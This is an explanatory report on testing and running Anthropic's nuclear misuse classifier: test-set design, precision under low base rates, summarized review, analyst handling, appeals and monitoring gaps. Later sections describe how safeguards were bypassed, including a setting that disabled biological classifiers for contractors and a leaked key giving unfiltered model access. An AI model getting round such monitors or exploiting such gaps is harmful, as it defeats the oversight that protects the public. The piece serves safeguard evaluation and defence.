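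A developer can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example for safeguards against misuse. In a safety case for the nuclear monitor, Anthropic would have to explain why 94.8% is enough for the threat it has in mind.

### Who could write a better test set

Most of a better test set should come from people who had no part in writing the indicators. Some of the prompts should be held out, meaning the developer doesn't see them until the classifier is finished. Once the developer uses them to correct the classifier, they are no longer a fair test, and someone has to write new ones.

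The developer can build the benign half without using secrets. University lecturers could contribute homework and exam questions, reactor engineers could describe problems they work on, and arms control researchers could add questions about treaties and inspections. The developer could also use nuclear conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Sharma and colleagues used. These come from real users, and sharing them with the NNSA wouldn't expose private Claude conversations.

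A physics department could run the whole test for false positives in a nuclear classifier, and would probably write better homework questions for it than a weapons agency would. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because these require very sensitive knowledge, but that is too strong for this classifier.

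Developers find it harder to write concerning prompts without government help. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers without detailed information about threats struggle to design effective tests or set meaningful thresholds. It also argues that harmful knowledge is harder to isolate in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry, because a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting material. Prompts are also harder to label as a result, because fewer facts are alarming in themselves.

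*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) suggests that the perceived need for classified access may explain why AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. The paper and the Forum, which funded the workshops behind it, both recommend concentrating on the security of nuclear material and facilities. Experts could use this approach to write general test prompts about theft of material, but it wouldn't cover turning that material into a weapon.

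For that work, the NNSA could keep a classified test set and run it through a copy of the classifier supplied by Anthropic, perhaps in the cloud environment for secret data that FedScoop described. The NNSA could then send back only the number of prompts the classifier flagged in each broad category. Anthropic would never see the prompts, so it couldn't train on them, even by accident.

The developer couldn't see which questions the classifier had missed in a secret test, so the agency would have to turn each serious miss into an unclassified hint, and some hints might be too vague to help. A secret test is therefore better for checking a finished classifier than for improving an unfinished one. It would at least show whether the shareable indicators had left a large gap.

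### What to include and how to report it

The hardest test uses pairs of similar prompts. For example, an engineer asks for help at a civilian fuel plant in one prompt, and in the other makes the same request but adds that inspectors must not find out about the plant. A classifier that gives both prompts the same score has failed to detect the detail that should change the label.

The set should also include several languages, with native speakers checking that translated prompts sound natural. It should include long conversations where the concerning request comes near the end or is spread over many messages, as well as long conversations that are benign throughout, to show whether length alone raises the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections for single harmful requests, single benign requests and conversations with several turns, so the company could presumably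 report nuclear results the same way.

Separate results matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. This invented breakdown gives exactly the published detection rate:

| Kind of concerning prompt | Prompts | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a wish for a weapon | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Asks for practical help with a weapons task | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Asks how to hide nuclear work | 20 | 15 | 75% |
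| Moves gradually towards weapons work | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Total | 230 | 218 | 94.8% |

This classifier would catch people who announce their plans but miss half of those who approach weapons work gradually. If the test set had contained 120 gradual conversations and 10 with announced plans, the classifier would have caught only about 71% of them.

Research on the models themselves shows the same need for separate results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a study of models' help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it did not test classifiers. By one measure, models gave expert-level instructions in all four fields but materially increased non-experts' abilities only in the radiological one. A single score for all four would have hidden this difference.

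To estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, a developer needs around 140 prompts. Testing five categories in four languages would therefore take 2,800 concerning prompts, plus at least 3,000 benign ones to look for rare false positives. At two minutes per prompt, an expert would need about 190 hours to check them all, or five weeks of full-time work. Weapons specialists are scarce and may not have that much time, but people from universities and the nuclear industry could check most of the benign prompts.

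### What outside testers would need

UK AISI recommends that third parties either collect evidence about a safeguard or assess the developer's evidence. It also sees value in publishing the developer's justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Anthropic has worked this way with government testers on its Constitutional Classifiers. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued to receive newer versions. The next table lists what they received and suggests possible nuclear equivalents.

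| What the government testers received | Why it helped | Possible nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the safeguards | They could find weaknesses before release | Early versions of the nuclear classifier |
| Models with no protection, full protection and levels in between | They could see what each safeguard added | Claude with and without its own refusals, monitored by the classifier |
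| Design documents, known weaknesses and detailed content rules | They could concentrate on the most important areas | The labelling rule and, if the NNSA agreed, the indicator list |
| Classifier scores during testing | They could adjust their tests as they worked | The score for every test conversation |

Ordinary users have none of this information, so such testing is harsher than most real misuse would be. A safeguard that holds up against well-informed specialists will probably hold up against less informed people too. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign part of the system's architecture instead of fixing a single fault.

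Anthropic found that working with testers over a long period was more useful than running a single test, and it was in daily contact with them at critical stages. It also pays the public to report weaknesses in some of its safeguards, which brings in more reports of more kinds. A public reward scheme would be awkward for a nuclear classifier because it would encourage strangers to write convincing weapons requests.

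CAISI and UK AISI would be more independent judges of the nuclear classifier than the NNSA, because neither agency is known to have written the classifier's indicators. But this public account of their work comes from Anthropic and gives no detection or false positive rates. Without such figures, outsiders would learn little about the classifier from a government agency's approval.

### Whether anyone has tested it independently

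Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the nuclear classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, but it also supplied the indicators and examples, so its check wasn't independent.

The outside testing that Anthropic has described mostly concerns risks other than nuclear weapons. In October 2024, UK AISI listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse as its priorities, without mentioning nuclear weapons. The sections on UK AISI's work in the Opus 5 system card cover cybersecurity and the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's description of its work with CAISI doesn't mention nuclear prompts either.

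Unpublished tests may exist, since a company or a government agency might keep its results secret.

Independent researchers can't easily fill the gap. They can test a safeguard that blocks answers by sending it prompts and seeing which ones it blocks, but they can't see when a monitor silently flags a conversation. Even to measure the monitor's false positive rate on homework questions, they would need Anthropic to run the prompts or share the scores.

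## Handling flagged conversations in live use

Nearly three in four prompts in the published test were concerning, but real users almost never seek help with a nuclear weapon. If a classifier had the same error rates in live use, most of the people it flagged could be innocent.

Suppose users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and 10 of them are concerning. The classifier detects 94.8% of the concerning ones, as it did in the test. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, a rate that the test was too small to rule out. It then flags about 9.5 concerning conversations and 1,000 benign ones, so its precision is:

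9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A company that suspended everyone on that list would shut out about 105 innocent users for each person it was looking for. A second review can remove most of these mistakes. If it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, the numbers look like this:

| | Concerning | Benign | Share concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear conversations | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
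| After the classifier | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 9 | 10 | 47% |

An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each conversation would need about 250 hours to read everything the classifier flagged, but less than 5 hours to read the 19 conversations left after the second review. However, the second review lowers the overall detection rate from 94.8% to 90%.

The 99% may be too high, because the only benign conversations that reach the second review are ones the classifier has already misjudged. If the review clears 90% of them, 100 remain flagged and precision is about 8%.

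A strict second review can also discard concerning conversations. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents in two stages, and thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage cut false flags about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the true ones. A nuclear review with similar results might leave 5 benign conversations and 4 of the 10 concerning ones. Its precision would be about 44%, close to the 47% above, so a developer that tracked only precision wouldn't notice that the system now missed six concerning conversations.

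### The Middle East false alarms

When events in the Middle East renewed public attention to nuclear weapons, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but it was writing two months after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Anthropic then put the flagged conversations through hierarchical summarization, which reviews several of them together, and the added context showed that the ones about the news were harmless.

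News can lower a classifier's precision in two ways. If a war triples the number of nuclear conversations to 300,000 while the number of concerning ones stays at 10, the classifier in the example produces 3,000 false flags instead of 1,000. The new conversations may also be harder to classify, because more people ask how a country could hide material or how soon it could have a bomb. If the false positive rate doubles to 2% as a result, the classifier produces 6,000 false flags and its precision falls below 0.2%.

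The developer could raise the threshold until news coverage subsides, but that would also lower the detection rate, perhaps just when a government or group has a new reason to want a weapon. An automatic second review can handle the extra flags without lowering the detection rate, if it has enough computing power.

### How hierarchical summarization works

Anthropic has published little about how it summarizes nuclear conversations, but in the general method, a model writes a short summary of each flagged conversation, such as "the user asks how long a country in the news would need to build a bomb". It then groups similar summaries and summarizes each group. A reviewer starts with the group summaries and opens individual conversations only where something looks wrong.

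Summarizing flagged conversations individually and then in groups saves a great deal of reading. A thousand conversations of 2,000 words each contain 2 million words. Summaries of 60 words each reduce that to 60,000, and 25 group summaries of 100 words each reduce it to 2,500, which a person can read in about ten minutes.

Grouping also reveals patterns that no single conversation shows. If 700 of the flagged conversations come from 690 accounts, nearly all within three days of an air strike, a reviewer can reasonably conclude that these people are following the news. Suppose three others come from one account over two weeks and move from reactor physics to practical weapons tasks. Each might look mild alone, but together they are more worrying because they match the indicator about progress.

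Clearing flagged conversations as a group can clear a concerning one with the rest. People who want a weapon also follow the news, so one of their conversations could fall into a group of 700 about a news story, and a 100-word summary of the group would probably omit it. Reading 20 of the 700 at random would find it only about 3% of the time. The developer could instead have the model list every conversation that doesn't fit its group, and send the highest-scoring conversations to a person regardless of group.

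A summary can also be wrong. If the model describes a request for help hiding nuclear work as "a question about inspections", everyone who relies on the summary will make the same mistake. Reviewers therefore need to read the original text before they act against a user, and the developer should occasionally compare summaries with the original conversations.

### Why these observations don't give a detection rate

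Besides the Middle East episode, Anthropic's evidence from live use is that the classifier caught prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know about it. This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the red teamers could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier.

But calculating a detection rate requires knowing the number of concerning conversations, including those the classifier missed. The Middle East conversations were benign, so they don't count toward that number. Anthropic has not published how many prompts the red teamers sent or how many the classifier missed. Its description of the result would also fit a test in which the classifier flagged 60 of 100 prompts. Red teamers testing a safeguard may also write more openly about weapons than someone with a real plan.

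The detection rate also applies only to conversations the classifier examines, and Anthropic ran it on just a percentage of traffic. If that were 20%, an invented figure, the classifier would catch about 19% of all concerning conversations:

0.20 × 0.948 ≈ 0.19

The chance of examining a repeat user depends on how the developer chooses the 20%. If it picks conversations at random, someone who has 30 concerning conversations will almost certainly have at least one examined, since the chance of missing all of them is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If it picks accounts at random and examines everything they send, the same person has an 80% chance of never being examined. But picking accounts allows the classifier to assess a selected person's whole course of work. Anthropic has not disclosed which method it uses.

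### What a human analyst does with a flag

*Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), a July 2026 job advertisement from Anthropic, describes an analyst who reads real exchanges with the company's models and quickly decides whether they are benign research or a credible attempt at harm. The analyst also investigates possible violations, documents evidence, handles urgent cases and improves the monitoring. Applicants need a degree in physics or a nuclear field, or relevant professional experience, and must have worked in content moderation or a similar job. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000.

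The job was one of 32 at Anthropic intended to prevent dangerous uses of AI, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. A spokesperson told Axios that the company hires such experts to test its systems before a model goes live, but most of the job's listed duties concern people already using Claude.

A job advertisement shows what a company wants in a new hire, so it can't establish how many nuclear analysts Anthropic has or how long a flagged conversation waits for an analyst's review. This one also doesn't name the NNSA classifier, although it says the analyst would help engineers improve "detection models".

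Suppose a user asks how to keep inspectors from noticing the work in a second building, and the classifier flags the conversation because an earlier message mentions a reactor. The analyst first decides how urgent it is. The analyst should review a request for help hiding nuclear work before a vague question about bomb physics, even if the question has a slightly higher score.

The analyst then reads the rest of the conversation. The user might be writing a film script, or the "reactor" might be a vessel in a chemical plant and the inspectors might be from the fire service. If the user seems to be hiding nuclear work, the analyst checks whether the account has other relevant conversations. The developer should limit this search to what the case requires, because the account may also contain medical questions or family arguments.

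Next, the analyst records which indicators are present, which passages support them and what innocent explanation they considered. The record should have enough detail for a second analyst to disagree with the first. This matters most for the few cases that could lead to a suspension or a report. The advertisement is for people who can make defensible decisions under time pressure, and they can't defend a decision later without a written reason.

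Analysts also need enough true cases to stay alert. Someone who has dismissed 500 flags in a row may dismiss the next one from habit. Adding invented examples of concerning conversations to the queue would let the developer measure how often analysts miss them.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do:

| Response | When it might fit | Harm if the user is innocent |
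|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | One weak sign, with nothing else on the account | The company keeps a record of a private conversation |
| Block the answer | The user asks directly for help with a weapons task | Interrupted homework or engineering work |
| Pass the request to a less capable model | The request is probably benign, but a strong answer could help weapons work | A weaker answer |
| Suspend the account | An analyst finds clear or repeated attempts | Loss of access and perhaps of unfinished work |
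| Report to the authorities | An analyst finds a credible danger to other people | An investigation of an innocent person |

The company can automate the first three responses more safely than the last two. Even after the second review in the worked example, about half of the 19 remaining users are innocent, so suspending them all would be unfair and reporting them all would be worse.

Blocking a conversation stops someone seeking a weapon from getting more help from it, but also alerts them that they have been detected. Logging lets the developer keep monitoring the warning signs while the model goes on answering. A developer that logs a serious request without blocking it is either relying on the model to refuse or accepting that the user may get help while an analyst gathers evidence. It should accept that risk only if someone will read the flag soon.

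Passing a request to a less capable model is a compromise between answering it normally and refusing it, and Anthropic does this for other subjects. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that can switch a request to an older model. The system card (Anthropic, 2026) lists the triggers as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work that speeds up frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The list does not include nuclear topics, though a question about the chemistry of nuclear fuel might incidentally trigger the chemistry classifier.

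When a conversation is flagged in Anthropic's apps, the user gets an answer from the latest Claude Opus model and a notice naming it. Companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface get a refusal by default, with a code for the category, and can choose to have another model answer. Flagged nuclear conversations could be handled the same way. A student whose homework problem was flagged would still get help, and would know why the answer came from a different model.

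Having an older model answer flagged conversations reduces the risk only if that model is much less able to help with weapons work. Outsiders can't check whether this is true for nuclear weapons.

### The biological cases of September 2026

No public case shows how Anthropic handles a real user flagged for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including conventional weapons and biological misuse, which is the nearest comparison, but not nuclear weapons. The omission is only weak evidence that the nuclear classifier found nothing serious, because Anthropic chose only its most notable cases and might keep a nuclear one secret.

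The report includes five biological cases. In one, a user asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines. The company became more suspicious because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, although they appeared to be civilians.

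Like the fuel engineer's messages, the grant text was not enough to settle the question. A classifier could have read the institute's name in the application, but someone had to know what kind of institute it was and why that mattered. Nuclear analysts would face the same problem with an engineer whose employer builds both power stations and military equipment. An affiliation can justify a closer look, but many people at military institutes do ordinary science.

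Even after investigating, Anthropic could not be certain that any of the users intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that they were working scientists, and that a search of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes milder wording from Anthropic's report. Anthropic was searching activity linked to hostile states' institutions, and described most of the 35 efforts as ordinary civilian science, with notable dual-use potential in some.

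Even a search aimed at institutions Anthropic already distrusted mostly found legitimate work. A similar nuclear search would probably find reactor engineers and medical physicists, and could mislead anyone who counted every result as a weapons case.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) says that Anthropic responded by banning accounts, blocking the networks they used and sharing its findings with governments and other companies. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions, because publicity could harm legitimate research. Leong also wrote that Anthropic moved suspicious accounts to older models, but the other coverage of the report doesn't confirm this. In the chikungunya case, according to Leong, the user turned to less restricted models after Claude refused. If so, a developer that passes requests to an older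 model needs to check that it isn't giving such users the less restricted model they were looking for.

Press coverage shows why withholding names was sensible. The summary of PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) described efforts by "bad actors". That term is fair for some of the cybercriminals in the report but harsh for scientists whose intentions Anthropic could not establish. Someone wrongly linked to nuclear weapons could lose a job or a security clearance even if the company later apologized.

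### Privacy and appeals

Anthropic did not share user conversations with the NNSA while testing the classifier, but an enforcement team has to read some of them. A developer can limit the intrusion by having analysts begin with summaries that leave out names, open the full text only when they record a reason, and delete cleared cases after a fixed period. It should also log who opens each conversation, so that it can detect employees who read them out of curiosity.

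Deleting cleared cases removes the record of past mistakes, which the developer needs to see what went wrong if an indicator turns out to be badly worded. The developer can keep the indicator, the score and the reason for clearing the case without keeping the user's words.

The company should write a separate rule for reports to the authorities before the first urgent case. The rule should specify what evidence justifies a report, who approves it, which agency receives it and how much of the conversation the company sends. A conversation might contain information that the government regards as Restricted Data, so the company also needs to agree with the NNSA on how its staff should store and transfer the text.

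We found little public information about appeals and no published description of how a user could contest a decision by Anthropic's nuclear classifier. As far as outsiders know, the classifier only monitors conversations, and users can't appeal flags they never hear about. A suspended user, however, loses access and may be able to supply evidence the analyst lacked, such as a course outline or a letter from an employer.

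A workable appeal process would tell the user the broad policy category behind the flag and send the appeal to an analyst who did not make the first decision. The developer has some reason not to reveal the exact sentence that triggered the flag, since that could help someone reword a dangerous request. But "you broke our rules" is too vague for an innocent user to answer.

The developer can also use successful appeals to estimate the minimum share of suspensions that were wrong. If it suspends 100 accounts, 20 users appeal and 10 win, at least 10% of the suspensions were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since some innocent users will move to another company's model instead of appealing.

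### Eleven months without biological classifiers

All of this assumes that the classifier runs on the conversation. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on conversations from a large group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure in detail.

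Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms they used. About 50,000 contractors, most of whom were allowed to hold open-ended conversations, generated around 133 million exchanges there.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. The people best placed to notice the problem saw no flags, just as they would have if no contractor had asked anything dangerous.

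Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a person with basic technical training who wanted a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have been hired as a red teamer before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. The results narrowed down like this:

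| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

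The search is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence that there was none. Finding nothing wrong in 30 of the 378 transcripts is still consistent with problems in up to about 10% of them, or about 38. Red teaming was also the role in which Anthropic thought a dangerous person could have been hired, and such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken a few more days.

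After the discovery, Anthropic considered other, similar gaps more likely. It also corrected its February risk report, which had not considered the contractors' platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access on the day it confirmed the problem.

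thezvi thinks there is a good chance that anyone who reports getting past Anthropic's classifiers bypassed them without having to fool them. The contractor gap supports this view, because a setting had switched classifiers off and making them more accurate would not have helped. Neither thezvi nor The Next Web mentions the nuclear classifier, so it is unclear whether the setting switched that off too.

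### Testing whether the monitor is running

A developer could find such a gap with a simple count. For every route by which people reach the model, it compares how many conversations the model handled with how many the classifier scored. In this invented example, the classifier is supposed to examine 20% of traffic:

| Route | Conversations handled | Expected scores | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
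| Phone and web apps | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 998,000 |
| Business customers | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 401,000 |
| Contractors | 400,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Staff tools | 100,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |

The zero is easy to notice, and the 6,000 suggests that some staff tools bypass the classifier. Anthropic's contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges on an average day, so a daily count would have exposed the gap almost immediately. The count has to use the model's own record of what it handled, because counting only the conversations that reached the monitoring system would leave the missing ones out of both columns.

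Someone also has to keep the list of routes to the model complete. In February, Anthropic left the contractors' platforms out of its risk assessment, and a count that started from that assessment would have missed them too. Whoever creates a new route should have to add it to the list before anyone can use it.

A count shows that the classifier produced scores, but not whether they reached the second review or an analyst. Planted test cases check those later steps. A tester sends a clearly concerning synthetic prompt through an ordinary account on each route, without telling the analysts, and records whether the classifier flagged it, whether the second review kept it and how long an analyst took to respond. Anthropic's red teamers ran a similar test by accident.

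A few test prompts are enough to find a broken route if the classifier examines every conversation. With a detection rate of 94.8%, it has a 0.052³ chance, or about 1 in 7,000, of missing three unrelated test prompts, so three misses almost certainly mean that something is broken. If the classifier examines only 20% of conversations, three misses are more likely than not even when everything works. The tester would need 22 misses in a row to be about 99% sure of a fault.

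The test prompts should contain no real weapons information, and a few senior staff should keep a list of them so that nobody reports an invented plot to the government. The prompts also shouldn't carry an internal label that changes how the system treats them. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers was meant for internal use, so test messages with that setting would have shown nothing about how the system handled ordinary users' messages.

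### Looking for what the classifier missed

Planted cases test the classifier only on the kinds of weapons work that the testers thought of. To find other kinds, people have to read conversations that the classifier didn't flag. In the worked example, about 99,000 of the 100,000 nuclear conversations are unflagged, and the expected number of concerning ones among them is 0.5. Reading 1,000 of them at random would find a concerning conversation about 0.5% of the time.

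Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations can't confirm a high detection rate either. If analysts read 3,000 of them and find nothing concerning, the true share of concerning conversations could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 99 missed conversations, ten times the total number of concerning ones in the example.

Analysts will find more of the classifier's mistakes if they focus on conversations where mistakes are likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold, those from accounts with several such conversations, or long technical exchanges in languages that the test covered poorly. They should still read some conversations at random, perhaps 200 a month, because a search guided by the classifier's scores will miss whatever the classifier scores near zero.

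A different detector can search far more text than people can, as when Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 over the contractors' messages. Every few months, a developer could run a newer model over a stored sample of nuclear conversations and give analysts only the cases where the two detectors' results differ. This requires keeping benign conversations for longer, so the sample should be small, with names removed and a fixed deletion date.

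### When to revise the list

Reviews of the indicator list could be six months apart at first. An earlier review should follow a surge of false flags, a successful appeal, a missed case, a new way to use the model, or the release of a much more capable model.

A more capable model can change what counts as dangerous. According to The Western Journal, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were too weak to help skilled users much with dangerous biology, so it aimed its safeguards mainly at novices. It could no longer say this of its current models and now restricts a much wider range of biological research. If a future model could give experienced nuclear engineers substantial help, an indicator list written to catch novices would be aimed at the wrong users.

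Revising the list after a burst of false flags can make it miss harmful conversations. After the Middle East episode, for example, a developer might add an exception for conversations about current events. That would clear most of the innocent users, but also anyone who mentioned the news before asking for practical help. A narrower exception could cover questions about what governments are doing, but not requests for help with the user's own nuclear work.

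Anthropic followed a better procedure when it changed Fable 5's biology classifier. After rewriting the rules, it made new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still triggered on harmful and dual-use research content and that it allowed more benign uses than before. For a nuclear list, the developer would test the new version on the old test prompts and the conversations that prompted the change, then let it score live traffic for a few weeks while the old version stays in use.

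The company can make many of these changes without the NNSA when they concern news, homework or fiction. But narrowing an indicator about weapons tasks requires the agency's knowledge, so the two organizations should agree on review dates and name the people responsible. Otherwise, an outdated indicator could stay on the list because nobody at the company feels qualified to remove it.
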